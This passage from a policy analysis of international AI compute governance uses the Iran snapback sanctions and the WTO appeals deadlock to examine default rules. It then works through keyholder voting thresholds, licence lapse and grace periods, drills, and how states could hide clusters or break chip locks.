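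On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. A week later the Council rejected, by the same margin, a proposal to extend the deal, according to the UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat dates the return of the sanctions to 27 September, but Britain's representative gave the date as 28 September in a meeting transcribed by the UN. The dates probably differ because midnight in Greenwich was still the evening of 27 September in New York.

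The default changed the result. Nine members voted against keeping the relief, and nine votes would have been enough to impose new sanctions, but Russia and China would have vetoed them. The default also saved time. The sanctions returned 30 days after the European notice, whereas the Council took 15 months to impose sanctions after the IAEA's 2005 finding against Iran.

### Blocking moves to another step

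Russia and China refused to accept that snapback had happened. They argued that the three European governments had no right to use the procedure, partly because those governments had violated the deal themselves. In their view, all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. The UN Secretariat and most Council members disagreed.

Russia and China could not reverse the default, but they could block later steps that still needed their agreement. The 1737 Committee, on which every Council member sits, oversees the sanctions. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), a briefing from an independent research organization, describes most of the obstruction up to June 2026.

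| Step after snapback | What it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a Council meeting on the committee's work | Nine votes, with no veto allowed | Held in March and June, by 11 votes to 2 |
| Choose the committee's chair | Agreement of the Council's members | No chair |
| Appoint eight experts to monitor violations | Consensus | Not appointed |
| Update the list of people and firms under sanctions | Consensus | Not updated |
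| Report to the Council every 90 days | Consensus | No report adopted |
| Handle requests for exemptions from the asset freeze | No objection from the committee | All 13 went through |

Russia and China also blocked the Council's programme of work in March and June because it included the committee's briefing. But the meetings still took place, because agenda votes are procedural and no member can veto them.

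On 10 September 2026 the committee still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Eleven members had voted in favour. The mandate was due to run out on 26 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Because it would lapse unless the Council renewed it, inaction favoured the two states that wanted no monitoring. Russia had ended the panel on North Korea with a similar veto in 2024, as Kenyon (2026) notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*.

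Most Council members therefore consider the sanctions back in force, but no UN panel is checking whether states obey them. According to VOA, the American government says Russia breached the sanctions by sending attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026. The United States is not a neutral source, and a working panel could have investigated the claim. Liberia proposed temporary reports by the Secretariat in place of a panel, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

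Before 1995, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every government agreed, including the loser. Since then, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have adopted each ruling unless all of them objected, including the winner. This made adoption almost automatic. But a losing government could appeal, and appointing appeal judges still required every member's consent.

The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, complaining that its judges exceeded their powers and missed their deadlines. An appeal needs three judges, and by December 2019 only one remained. A government that lost a case could still appeal, but the body could not hear the case. Members could not adopt the ruling while the appeal was pending. Indonesia appealed in this way in December 2022, after losing a case that the European Union brought against Indonesia's ban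 on nickel ore exports. Some members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but they cannot force others to join.

| Rule | If nobody decides | What it takes to change that | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspection | It goes ahead | 31 of 41 votes within 12 hours | None known |
| Nuclear test ban inspection | It does not start | 30 of 51 votes within 96 hours | Treaty not in force |
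| IEA oil sharing | It starts, once the secretariat makes a finding | A special majority in the last 48-hour step | Apparently none |
| WTO ruling | Members adopt it, unless someone appeals | An objection from every member | Routine, but often stalled by appeals since 2019 |
| Snapback | Sanctions return | Nine votes and no veto within 30 days | September 2025 |

In both the Iranian and the trade cases, the default worked as written, and its opponents then blocked a different step. Drafters of a compute treaty would need to check every step that requires agreement, including appointments and budgets. A rule that officials stay in office until governments agree on their successors would have kept the trade appeals body working. It would not have helped the Iran panel, which had no members when the dispute began. For that panel, the Secretariat would have needed the power to fill empty seats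 from a list governments had approved in advance.

### Goldschmidt's automatic consequences

Goldschmidt, the former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wanted to settle the consequences of a violation before anyone knew which state would commit it. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, set out three rules:

- Any special report by the director-general on a particular state would count as a report of non-compliance unless it said otherwise.
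- If the board found a state in non-compliance and the state did not cooperate fully, a standing Security Council resolution would oblige it to suspend uranium enrichment and other sensitive work.
- If a state gave notice of leaving the NPT after such a finding, another standing resolution would treat this as a threat to peace and require the state to surrender the nuclear material and equipment it had received under safeguards.

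The rule on reports would have made ElBaradei's choice of the word "breach" in 2003 irrelevant. It would also have covered his reports on South Korea and Egypt. But the two resolutions would take effect only after the board made a finding, and the board could still have declined to make one. Iran's friends on the board would therefore have had even more reason to delay a finding.

Goldschmidt anticipated the objection that officials might avoid writing special reports and mention serious breaches only in the Agency's annual report. He considered the risk very low, because a cover-up would ruin the Agency's credibility if a secret programme came to light. The board could also soften the consequences, as it did for Libya. ElBaradei's silence on Iran in early 2005 and the WHO's hesitation over Ebola in 2014 give some reason to doubt that the risk is so low. Officials may take longer to write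 a report if they know it will automatically lead to penalties.

The Security Council has not adopted either resolution. Its permanent members know which states they would want to protect, even if they may not know which state will break the rules next. Findlay doubts that any automatic process could fit such varied cases, but that doubt is less serious for a refused inspection than for a judgement about a government's intentions.

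### Licences that lapse and licences that continue

Suppose five keyholders share control of a cluster and any decision takes three votes. Under a lapse rule, the cluster stops unless three keyholders vote to renew its licence, while under a continuation rule it keeps running unless three vote to stop it.

| Votes to run, votes to stop, no answer | Lapse rule | Continuation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | Runs | Runs |
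| 2, 2, 1 | Stops | Runs |
| 2, 0, 3 | Stops | Runs |
| 0, 2, 3 | Stops | Runs |
| 1, 4, 0 | Stops | Stops |

The rules give different results only when neither side has three votes. Three keyholders could shut down a rival's cluster under a lapse rule, or protect a dangerous training run under a continuation rule, just by not answering their messages. Some keyholders would also stay silent for innocent reasons, like the Yemeni ambassador who had no instructions when the Council voted on Kuwait.

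Chips with expiring licences need both a physical default and a legal one. The physical default is that a chip eventually stops if no signature arrives, regardless of the treaty. The legal default, set by the treaty, is whether the signing software sends a signature while the keyholders disagree. For example, the software could renew ordinary licences automatically unless three keyholders objected. Hospitals and businesses would then keep running during a political deadlock, but stolen chips would still stop.

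Security Council resolution 2231 allowed automatic approval of nuclear-related sales to Iran, but only after a review. A commission of participants in the Iran nuclear deal had up to 30 working days to examine each proposed sale. If it recommended the sale, the sale counted as approved unless the Security Council rejected it within five working days. A compute treaty could likewise require a technical review of each class of routine work before the software began renewing licences for it.

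After a credible alarm, the default could change so that the software stopped signing until three keyholders cleared the cluster. A government that wanted its chips back would then have to help the keyholders reach a decision. The treaty would need to name the inspectors or instruments whose alarm could trigger this change. It should also specify whether a state that has left the treaty can still raise an alarm, because governments can easily disagree about this, as the American claim of 2020 shows.

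A government could reject the legality of such a suspension, as Russia and China rejected snapback, but the chips still would not run unless it broke their security or obtained the signing keys. The sanctions on Iran, by contrast, depend on governments to enforce them, including some that deny the sanctions exist. A government could still obstruct a compute keyholder by refusing to appoint new keyholders or pay for its staff. Under a lapse rule, either refusal could eventually stop clusters worldwide.

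The body could also deadlock after suspending a cluster. If the cluster always restarted after three days, the accused government could keep inspectors out until then. If restarting it required a vote, rival governments could keep it off even after inspectors had found nothing. The treaty could instead continue the suspension if the government refused to admit inspectors, but end it after a fixed time if the government admitted them and they found no violation. Governments would probably still argue over what counted as full access, so the treaty would have to list the rooms, records and machines that inspectors could examine.

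### Grace periods and reduced capacity

A grace period would let a cluster keep running for a limited time after its licence expired. This would protect users from a network fault or a missing keyholder. But the chip could not distinguish a refusal from a broken connection. An operator who expected a refusal could unplug the cable, blame a fault and keep running for the whole grace period. The keyholder would therefore have to count the grace period as part of the time needed to stop any cluster.

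Running the chips more slowly would make a longer grace period safer. On the figures of Scher and colleagues, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100 chips. If a cluster has N chips running at a fraction c of full speed, a grace period of G hours is too short for the whole run as long as

N × c × G < 280,000.

| Cluster | Full speed | Quarter speed | One-tenth speed |
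|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 28 hours | 4.7 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 chips | 2.8 hours | 11 hours | 28 hours |

These are the longest grace periods that would be safe if a forbidden run had not yet started when the licence expired. If it was already half finished, the safe period would be half as long. A single grace period for every cluster would be a mistake, because in 24 hours at full speed 10,000 chips could not finish the run, while 100,000 chips could finish more than eight such runs.

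Reduced capacity would also do little against a cyberattack that needed only a few chips. It would suit a disagreement over paperwork better than an alarm about a system already causing harm. Slower connections between the chips would be another option for clusters that mainly serve the public.

### When to stop first

Comparing the cost of a suspension with the suspected harm, as before, is a rough way to decide whether to stop a cluster before investigating an alarm. A more exact test counts the cost only when the alarm is false. Let q be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm if the work continues, and D the cost of a needless stop. Here H and D are amounts of money, not hours as in the earlier time budget.

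If the cluster keeps running, the expected loss is qH. If it stops in time to prevent all the harm, the expected loss is (1 − q)D . Stopping first is better if

qH > (1 − q)D,

which is the same as q > D/(H + D).

In an invented example, q is 2 percent, H is $10 billion and D is $50 million. Letting the cluster run has an expected cost of $200 million, and stopping it has an expected cost of $49 million. The keyholders should stop first, even though the alarm is 98 percent likely to be false. With these values of H and D, stopping first is better whenever q is above about 0.5 percent.

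The example assumes that a stop always works. If stopping prevented the harm in only a quarter of real cases, the expected benefit would fall from $200 million to $50 million, barely more than the $49 million cost of needless stops. Stopping first can therefore be pointless if the stop is carried out too slowly, even when the harm would be very large.

The keyholders would rarely know q precisely. Suppose they think their sensors are equally likely to be good, with 3.9 percent of alarms real, or poor, with 0.1 percent real. The average is still 2 percent, so stopping first is still the better choice for a single alarm. But if they knew the sensors were poor, letting the cluster run would cost only $10 million on average, while stopping it would cost about $50 million. Finding out which kind of sensor they had before acting would save them about $20 million per alarm on average. Waiting an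 hour to find out would be worthwhile only if the harm occurred within that hour in fewer than about one in ten real alarms.

False alarms also add up. If a real emergency occurs once every ten years on average, and H and D are the same as before, stopping every time would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year.

| False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real | Yearly cost of needless stops | Yearly harm prevented |
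|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 2% | $245 million | $1 billion |
| 9.9 | 1% | $495 million | $1 billion |
| 20 | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 50 | 0.2% | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |

Better sensors could therefore be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The keyholders would also learn from false alarms how good their existing sensors were. If they began by thinking that good and poor sensors were equally likely, each false alarm would make them more confident that theirs were poor. After 56 in a row, q would fall below the threshold and they should stop switching clusters off first. At about five alarms a year, that would take 11 years.

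A rival government could also raise false alarms on purpose. Each one would cost the victim $50 million and the accuser almost nothing. The treaty could make the accuser pay for every false alarm, but this would discourage honest warnings too. A government that believed an alarm had a 2 percent chance of being real would expect to pay $49 million for raising it, while most of the benefit might go to other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because a state may have to pay only if it abused its right to request an inspection. A similar rule for compute would require the keyholder to show that the accuser invented the evidence or knew it was wrong, which might be difficult if the evidence came from secret intelligence.

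## An emergency procedure for compute, worked through with numbers

A government can cause delay by exploiting a single weak step, so the rules on who may act alone and on what happens by default have to work together. The procedure in this section uses invented details for illustration, and a treaty conference could reasonably choose other numbers.

Under the procedure, three deputies to the director-general work in well-spaced time zones, each on duty for eight hours a day. A panel of five keyholders from different countries votes by digitally signing an order. A board of member states can overrule the deputies or the panel by a simple majority of the votes cast. Training clusters run on six-hour licences, and inspectors stationed at each large site can shut it down by hand. Every alarm or request goes to all three deputies and all five keyholders at once.

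### The timetable

| Decision | Who may act at once | Panel | Board | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a planned run | Nobody | Four of five, within 14 days | Hears appeals within 14 more days | The run does not start |
| Renew a licence | Signing software | Three of five may object within 6 hours | No role | The licence renews |
| Suspend on suspicion | One deputy, within 6 hours of the alarm | Three of five confirm within 1 hour of the order | Votes within 72 hours of the order | Renewals stop at hour 6 |
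| Halt in an emergency | One deputy, within 1 hour of the alarm | Three of five confirm within 1 hour of the order | Votes within 72 hours of the order | Inspectors at the site shut it down |
| Grant urgent access | One deputy, for a small reserve licence | Three of five, within 2 hours of the request | Reviews the grant within 72 hours | The reserve licence runs for up to 72 hours |

A deputy who thinks an alarm is false must sign a written clearance to keep the cluster running. If the deputy does nothing, the cluster stops, so a government that wants it to keep running has to persuade the deputy to sign a clearance that the deputy will later have to defend. If the cluster serves hospitals or other essential services, a full stop needs two deputies.

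If fewer than three keyholders confirm a suspension or a halt within the hour, the cluster may run again, but with connections between its chips too slow for large-scale training. A late confirmation still restores the full stop.

If the board misses its 72-hour deadline, whichever restriction is in force continues until inspectors have had full access for seven days and found no violation.

The reserve licence covers 1,000 chips. Over 72 hours they could provide 72,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of the 280,000 that a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP needs. But a developer can save an unfinished model and resume training later, so four such licences would be enough for the whole run. The reserve chips should therefore have slow connections too, and the treaty should limit how often a state can use them.

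### Whether enough keyholders answer

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. The choice affects how often the group fails to act and how often it acts wrongly.

Suppose each of the five keyholders answers within an hour with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least three answer is

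10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

With p = 0.9, the chance that at least three of the five keyholders answer is 99.1 percent, so the panel fails about once in 117 attempts. If a government pressures two keyholders into not answering, the other three must all answer. The chance of that falls to 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, and the panel fails more than once in four attempts.

The last column of the next table assumes that each keyholder has an independent 10 percent chance of signing an order that should not go out, whether through error, bribery or a stolen key.

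| Signatures needed | Enough answer (p = 0.9) | Enough answer, two silenced | Enough answer (p = 0.64) | Wrongful order succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 99.95% | 97.2% | 94.0% | 8.1% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 72.9% | 74.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 0% | 40.9% | 0.05% |

The theft of about $100 million from Harmony, a cryptocurrency company, in June 2022 showed the weakness of a low threshold. A security expert quoted in The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say* put the total number of keys at five, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2022) put it at four, but on both accounts two keys were enough to move the money.

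A high threshold can fail without an attacker. The International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three of its trustees' keys to read the results of its 2025 election. One trustee lost his key, so the association had to void the election, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It will now require only two of the three keys, according to heise online's *Key gone*.

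The sample procedure requires four of five signatures to approve a planned run because a wrongful approval may be irreversible and the panel has two weeks to decide. If each keyholder has a 0.99 probability of answering within that time, the probability that at least four answer is 99.9 percent. Two silent keyholders could still block a run, so the developer can appeal to the board. Requiring two signatures for a suspension instead of three would be faster, but it would let a state with two friendly keyholders confirm any suspension of a rival's cluster.

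The figure of 0.64 comes from *Exercise Crystal*, which analyses sixteen WHO exercises held in the Western Pacific between 2008 and 2024. In these drills, WHO tried to reach the official contact points that governments must keep available day and night. It reached 99 percent of the participating countries by email, but on average only 64 percent by telephone. The telephone figure rose from 29 percent in 2016 to 87 percent in 2017, and was 60 percent in 2024.

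An email can arrive while its recipient is asleep, so the telephone figure is the more cautious guide for a one-hour deadline. Full-time keyholders should do better than health officials with many other duties. If they did not, each could be given an alternate. When two people each answer 64 percent of the time, independently, at least one of them will answer 87 percent of the time, and the chance of reaching at least three of five would rise from 75 to 98 percent.

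A keyholder who had to consult several ministries before signing might also answer the telephone at once and still miss the deadline. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) covered 121 of these national contact points. The main difficulties they reported included poor access to important ministries in their own countries and a lack of cooperation from those ministries.

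### Why failures come together

The calculation assumes that keyholders fail to answer independently of one another, but political pressure affects several of them at once. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten nobody applies pressure and each keyholder answers with probability 0.95. In the tenth case a powerful state objects, and the probability falls to 0.45. The average is still 0.9, but the panel now gets at least three answers only 94 percent of the time, so it fails seven times as often as the simple calculation predicts. Under pressure it succeeds only 41 percent of the time, so a keyholder body could report a high average response rate and still fail in most of the cases that matter.

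A shared cause has already disrupted one real group of keyholders. ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's address system, gathers trusted experts four times a year to create the digital signatures that protect the top level of that system. It spreads these experts around the world to reduce risk. When the pandemic disrupted travel in March 2020, Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, reported that some experts had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or company restrictions, and others could not get flights. The organizers no longer had high confidence of reaching a quorum. In a June presentation, ICANN (2020) called the dispersal of roles "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such a threat.

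ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) records that the board approved a fallback on 16 April, one week before the ceremony. The experts' keys went to staff members in the Los Angeles area, and seven people held the ceremony in person while the experts followed remotely. They produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible (The Register, 2020).

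This worked well for internet addresses, where the main danger is that the signatures run out. But if keyholders signed nine months of compute licences in advance, they would be unable to stop a cluster during that time, and keys held by one organization's staff in one city would be easier to seize. A compute treaty needs its own fallback before the first crisis, such as alternates who live in the same regions as the keyholders but work for different employers. The treaty should allow these alternates to sign only short licences.

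### A suspected training run in a powerful state

In this invented case, a powerful member state hosts a cluster of 10,000 chips. The operator has declared that it only runs finished models for the public, but it has begun a forbidden training run that will take 28 hours.

| Hour | What happens | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run begins | The licence has just renewed automatically |
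| 3 | Sensors detect far more traffic between chips than the declared work needs | The state could have disabled the sensors |
| 4 | The operator blames a network test; the government asks for 48 hours to investigate | The deputy could agree to wait |
| 6 | The deputy orders a suspension, and renewals stop | The deputy could ask for a second reading first |
| 7 | Three keyholders have confirmed; two stopped answering after calls from their governments | One more silence would leave the order unconfirmed |
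| 12 | The last licence has expired | The operator could have stored extra licences |
| 30 | The government refuses to admit inspectors, and its allies ask the board for more evidence | The board could adjourn |
| 78 | The board's deadline passes without a majority, and the suspension continues | The government could try to remove the locks |

The 48 hours the government requested would end at hour 52, a day after the run had finished. The deputy can refuse to let the chips run while the government prepares its explanation, and still offer to hear it at any time.

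The chips stop somewhere between hour 6 and hour 12, when the run is between 21 and 43 percent complete. If the deputy had done nothing, renewals would have stopped at hour 9 and the chips by hour 15, still well before the end of the run. With 24-hour licences, the chips could have kept running until hour 30.

Pressuring a third keyholder would get the government new licences for the cluster, but only with slow connections, so the training would nearly stop. This protection could weaken if developers learned to train large models with little traffic between machines.

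If the alarm was false, the government could admit inspectors at hour 30 and have its cluster back by hour 198 at the latest. The idle chips would have cost about $1.7 million by then. A government might also refuse inspectors because the site held military secrets unrelated to the alarm, and it would then face the same penalties as a guilty one. An agreed list of what inspectors may see would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

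On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same run would take 2.8 hours and finish before the alarm sounded at hour 3, so no voting rule could stop it. The only protection would be to keep the connections slow from the start on any cluster not approved for large-scale training.

### A request for compute during a cyberattack

In the second invented case, attackers have broken into the systems that run a country's electricity grid. The country's government asks for 5,000 chips so that an existing AI model can search the grid's software for the weaknesses the attackers are using. A rival state objects that the same search would reveal weaknesses in its own grid.

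| Time after request | What happens | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The request arrives with records of the attack | The attack may have cut the government's usual connection |
| 0:10 | The deputy on duty has not answered, so the request passes to the next | Both deputies could depend on the same failed network |
| 0:20 | The second deputy releases the reserve licence for 1,000 chips | The deputy could wait for proof of the attack |
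| 0:45 | The rival calls the request a pretext and demands an independent investigation | Keyholders could treat the demand as a reason to wait |
| 2:00 | Two keyholders have approved, two have refused, and one wants more evidence | The full grant misses its deadline |
| 5:00 | Independent engineers confirm the attack, and the third keyholder approves | The engineers could need access to secret systems |
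| 72:00 | The board reviews the grant | The rival could seek to end it early |

Suppose the search needs 20,000 chip-hours. If the panel had approved the full request at the two-hour deadline, the defenders would have finished about 5.7 hours after asking. The dispute delayed approval until hour 5, so they finish after 8.1 hours, which is 2.4 hours later. If the third keyholder had never approved, the defenders would have needed about 20 hours to finish the search on the reserve chips alone. Without a reserve licence, the rival could have prevented the search by persuading one undecided keyholder to keep asking questions.

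The rival's objection has some merit, because many countries buy their grid software from the same companies. The keyholders could require the defenders to report every weakness to the software's maker within a day or so. The rival could still say that a day is long enough to exploit one. But refusing the compute would leave the defenders unaware of weaknesses that the existing attackers already know about.

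If the request was false, the full grant would be riskier than the reserve licence, because 5,000 chips with fast connections could complete a forbidden run in 56 hours. The connections between these chips should therefore stay slow too, unless the keyholders specifically approve fast ones.

### Drills and what they have shown

International organizations already rehearse emergencies, and their results suggest what to measure. The simplest nuclear drill, according to the IAEA, tests whether governments can answer an alert at any hour within a set time. The largest is held every three to five years. The one in June 2025 lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organizations (IAEA, 2025).

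The most useful published results come from an earlier exercise in that series. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) describes a simulated attack with radioactive material in Morocco. Translation, review and approval slowed the Moroccan team that exchanged messages with the IAEA, and the work at times overwhelmed the team. Europol, the European Union's police agency, could spare only one specialist and so could not cover three shifts. It also had no agreement to share confidential information with the IAEA.

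With few exceptions, the participating countries did not consult one another about how to protect people. The evaluators saw little or no improvement in this since the exercises of 2005 and 2008, although information exchange had improved. A shared computer system can make it easier for governments to send messages without making them more willing to decide together.

The participants rated most of their own performance satisfactory or excellent, and only 17 of the 26 expected evaluations assessed whether they had met the objectives. NATO's disaster centre noted that governments take much longer to offer and accept help in a real emergency than they did in the exercise. The report recommended that decision-makers play their own roles and that the IAEA look for ways to extend the exercise over several days. A compute exercise should follow both recommendations, because a one-day rehearsal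 would end before the board's 72-hour deadline.

Repetition seems to help with simple tasks. In the first year of the WHO's Western Pacific drills, five countries reported the invented outbreak on time, compared with 26 in 2018, according to the WHO (2018). Some of the rise may reflect wider participation. Gains can also be lost. In 2024, 57 percent of participants reported the event, down from 96 percent in 2022. The WHO has since added worldwide exercises. It reported in 2026 that the second built on countries' recommendations after the first, in April 2025.

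Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately rehearsing for a major AI incident. These rehearsals may improve the companies' plans, but a keyholder body would need to practise with the companies, because their engineers would know most about what a cluster was doing.

To test the sample procedure, the organization could send an unannounced alarm at a random hour each month and time how long each deputy and keyholder took to return a valid signature. The alarm should look real, but the signatures should work only on a small test cluster, so that a drill could not switch off a hospital's computers. The American National Tsunami Warning Center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2026) is a simple model for the timing because it was sent to measure transmission times and named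 the offices that had to reply. Once a year, governments would also rehearse a full case, including the board's vote.

Twelve drills a year would identify most unreliable keyholders. If the organization reviewed anyone who missed four or more, it would review a keyholder who answers 90 percent of the time in about 3 percent of years, by bad luck, and a keyholder who answers 64 percent of the time in 68 percent of years. A few extra drills for people with two or three misses would identify more of the remaining unreliable keyholders.

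Ordinary drills cannot measure political pressure, because no foreign minister calls a keyholder during one. The yearly exercise should include officials who play an angry government and call the keyholders with threats and offers. The organization should also compare response times in drills with those in real cases. If keyholders take ten minutes in a drill and five hours when the cluster belongs to a powerful state, the difference roughly measures the pressure, though real cases also take more thought.

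That comparison requires a log of when each alarm arrived, who received it, and when each person answered. ICANN streamed its 2020 ceremony online and published the script. A compute body could not be so open about an active case, but it could publish response times within days. It might leave out the names at first, so an attacker could not identify the slowest keyholders.

The first warning sign to look for is repeated requests for more evidence. One request may be sensible, but a second is more suspicious if the keyholder did not say beforehand what evidence would be enough, or asks for more only when certain states are involved. The body should also investigate if the same keyholders fall silent together, if deputies clear alarms from one country more often than similar alarms elsewhere, or if posts stay vacant. Repeated requests for longer licences can also be a warning, although engineers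 may have good technical reasons for them.

### Hidden clusters and broken locks

The procedure starts only when somebody raises an alarm, so it cannot stop a cluster that nobody knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes recording where chips are, through inspections or monitoring at the factories that make them, and tracking them from then on. Chips that left the factory before the tracking began could be hard to find. According to the paper, a state could also spread a secret training run over several smaller sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. One such site could finish a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in 56 hours, or the run from the first scenario in 32 hours if the operator had copied out the unfinished model before the chips stopped.

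Operators could also hide forbidden work on known clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which an operator has to account for all the work its chips could have done. The accounts would need to be extremely accurate, because a forbidden run uses only 2.8 hours of a 100,000-chip cluster's time, or about 0.03 percent of its annual capacity. Ordinary faults and repairs could easily use more.

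The other limit is that a state physically controls the chips on its territory. It can expel the inspectors, cut the sensors' cables and try to remove the locks. The thousands of security circuits in Petrie's design would make removing the locks difficult, but a capable state would need to unlock only part of a cluster. A thousand chips, one percent of a cluster of 100,000, could finish a forbidden run in less than 12 days.

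Ansari finds that commercial chips are still substantially less secure than they would need to be against a state that can take them apart, though the gap is narrowing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that forged licences could also be used to get round the locks. A state could also avoid the locks by making its own chips without them, if it were able to.

Against a determined state, the procedure could at most give warning. If the sensors stopped transmitting or the inspectors had to leave, the keyholders would know within hours that something was wrong, and the locks might hold for days or weeks. Other governments, not the keyholders, would then have to decide whether to cut off the state's supply of chips, impose sanctions or do something more drastic.
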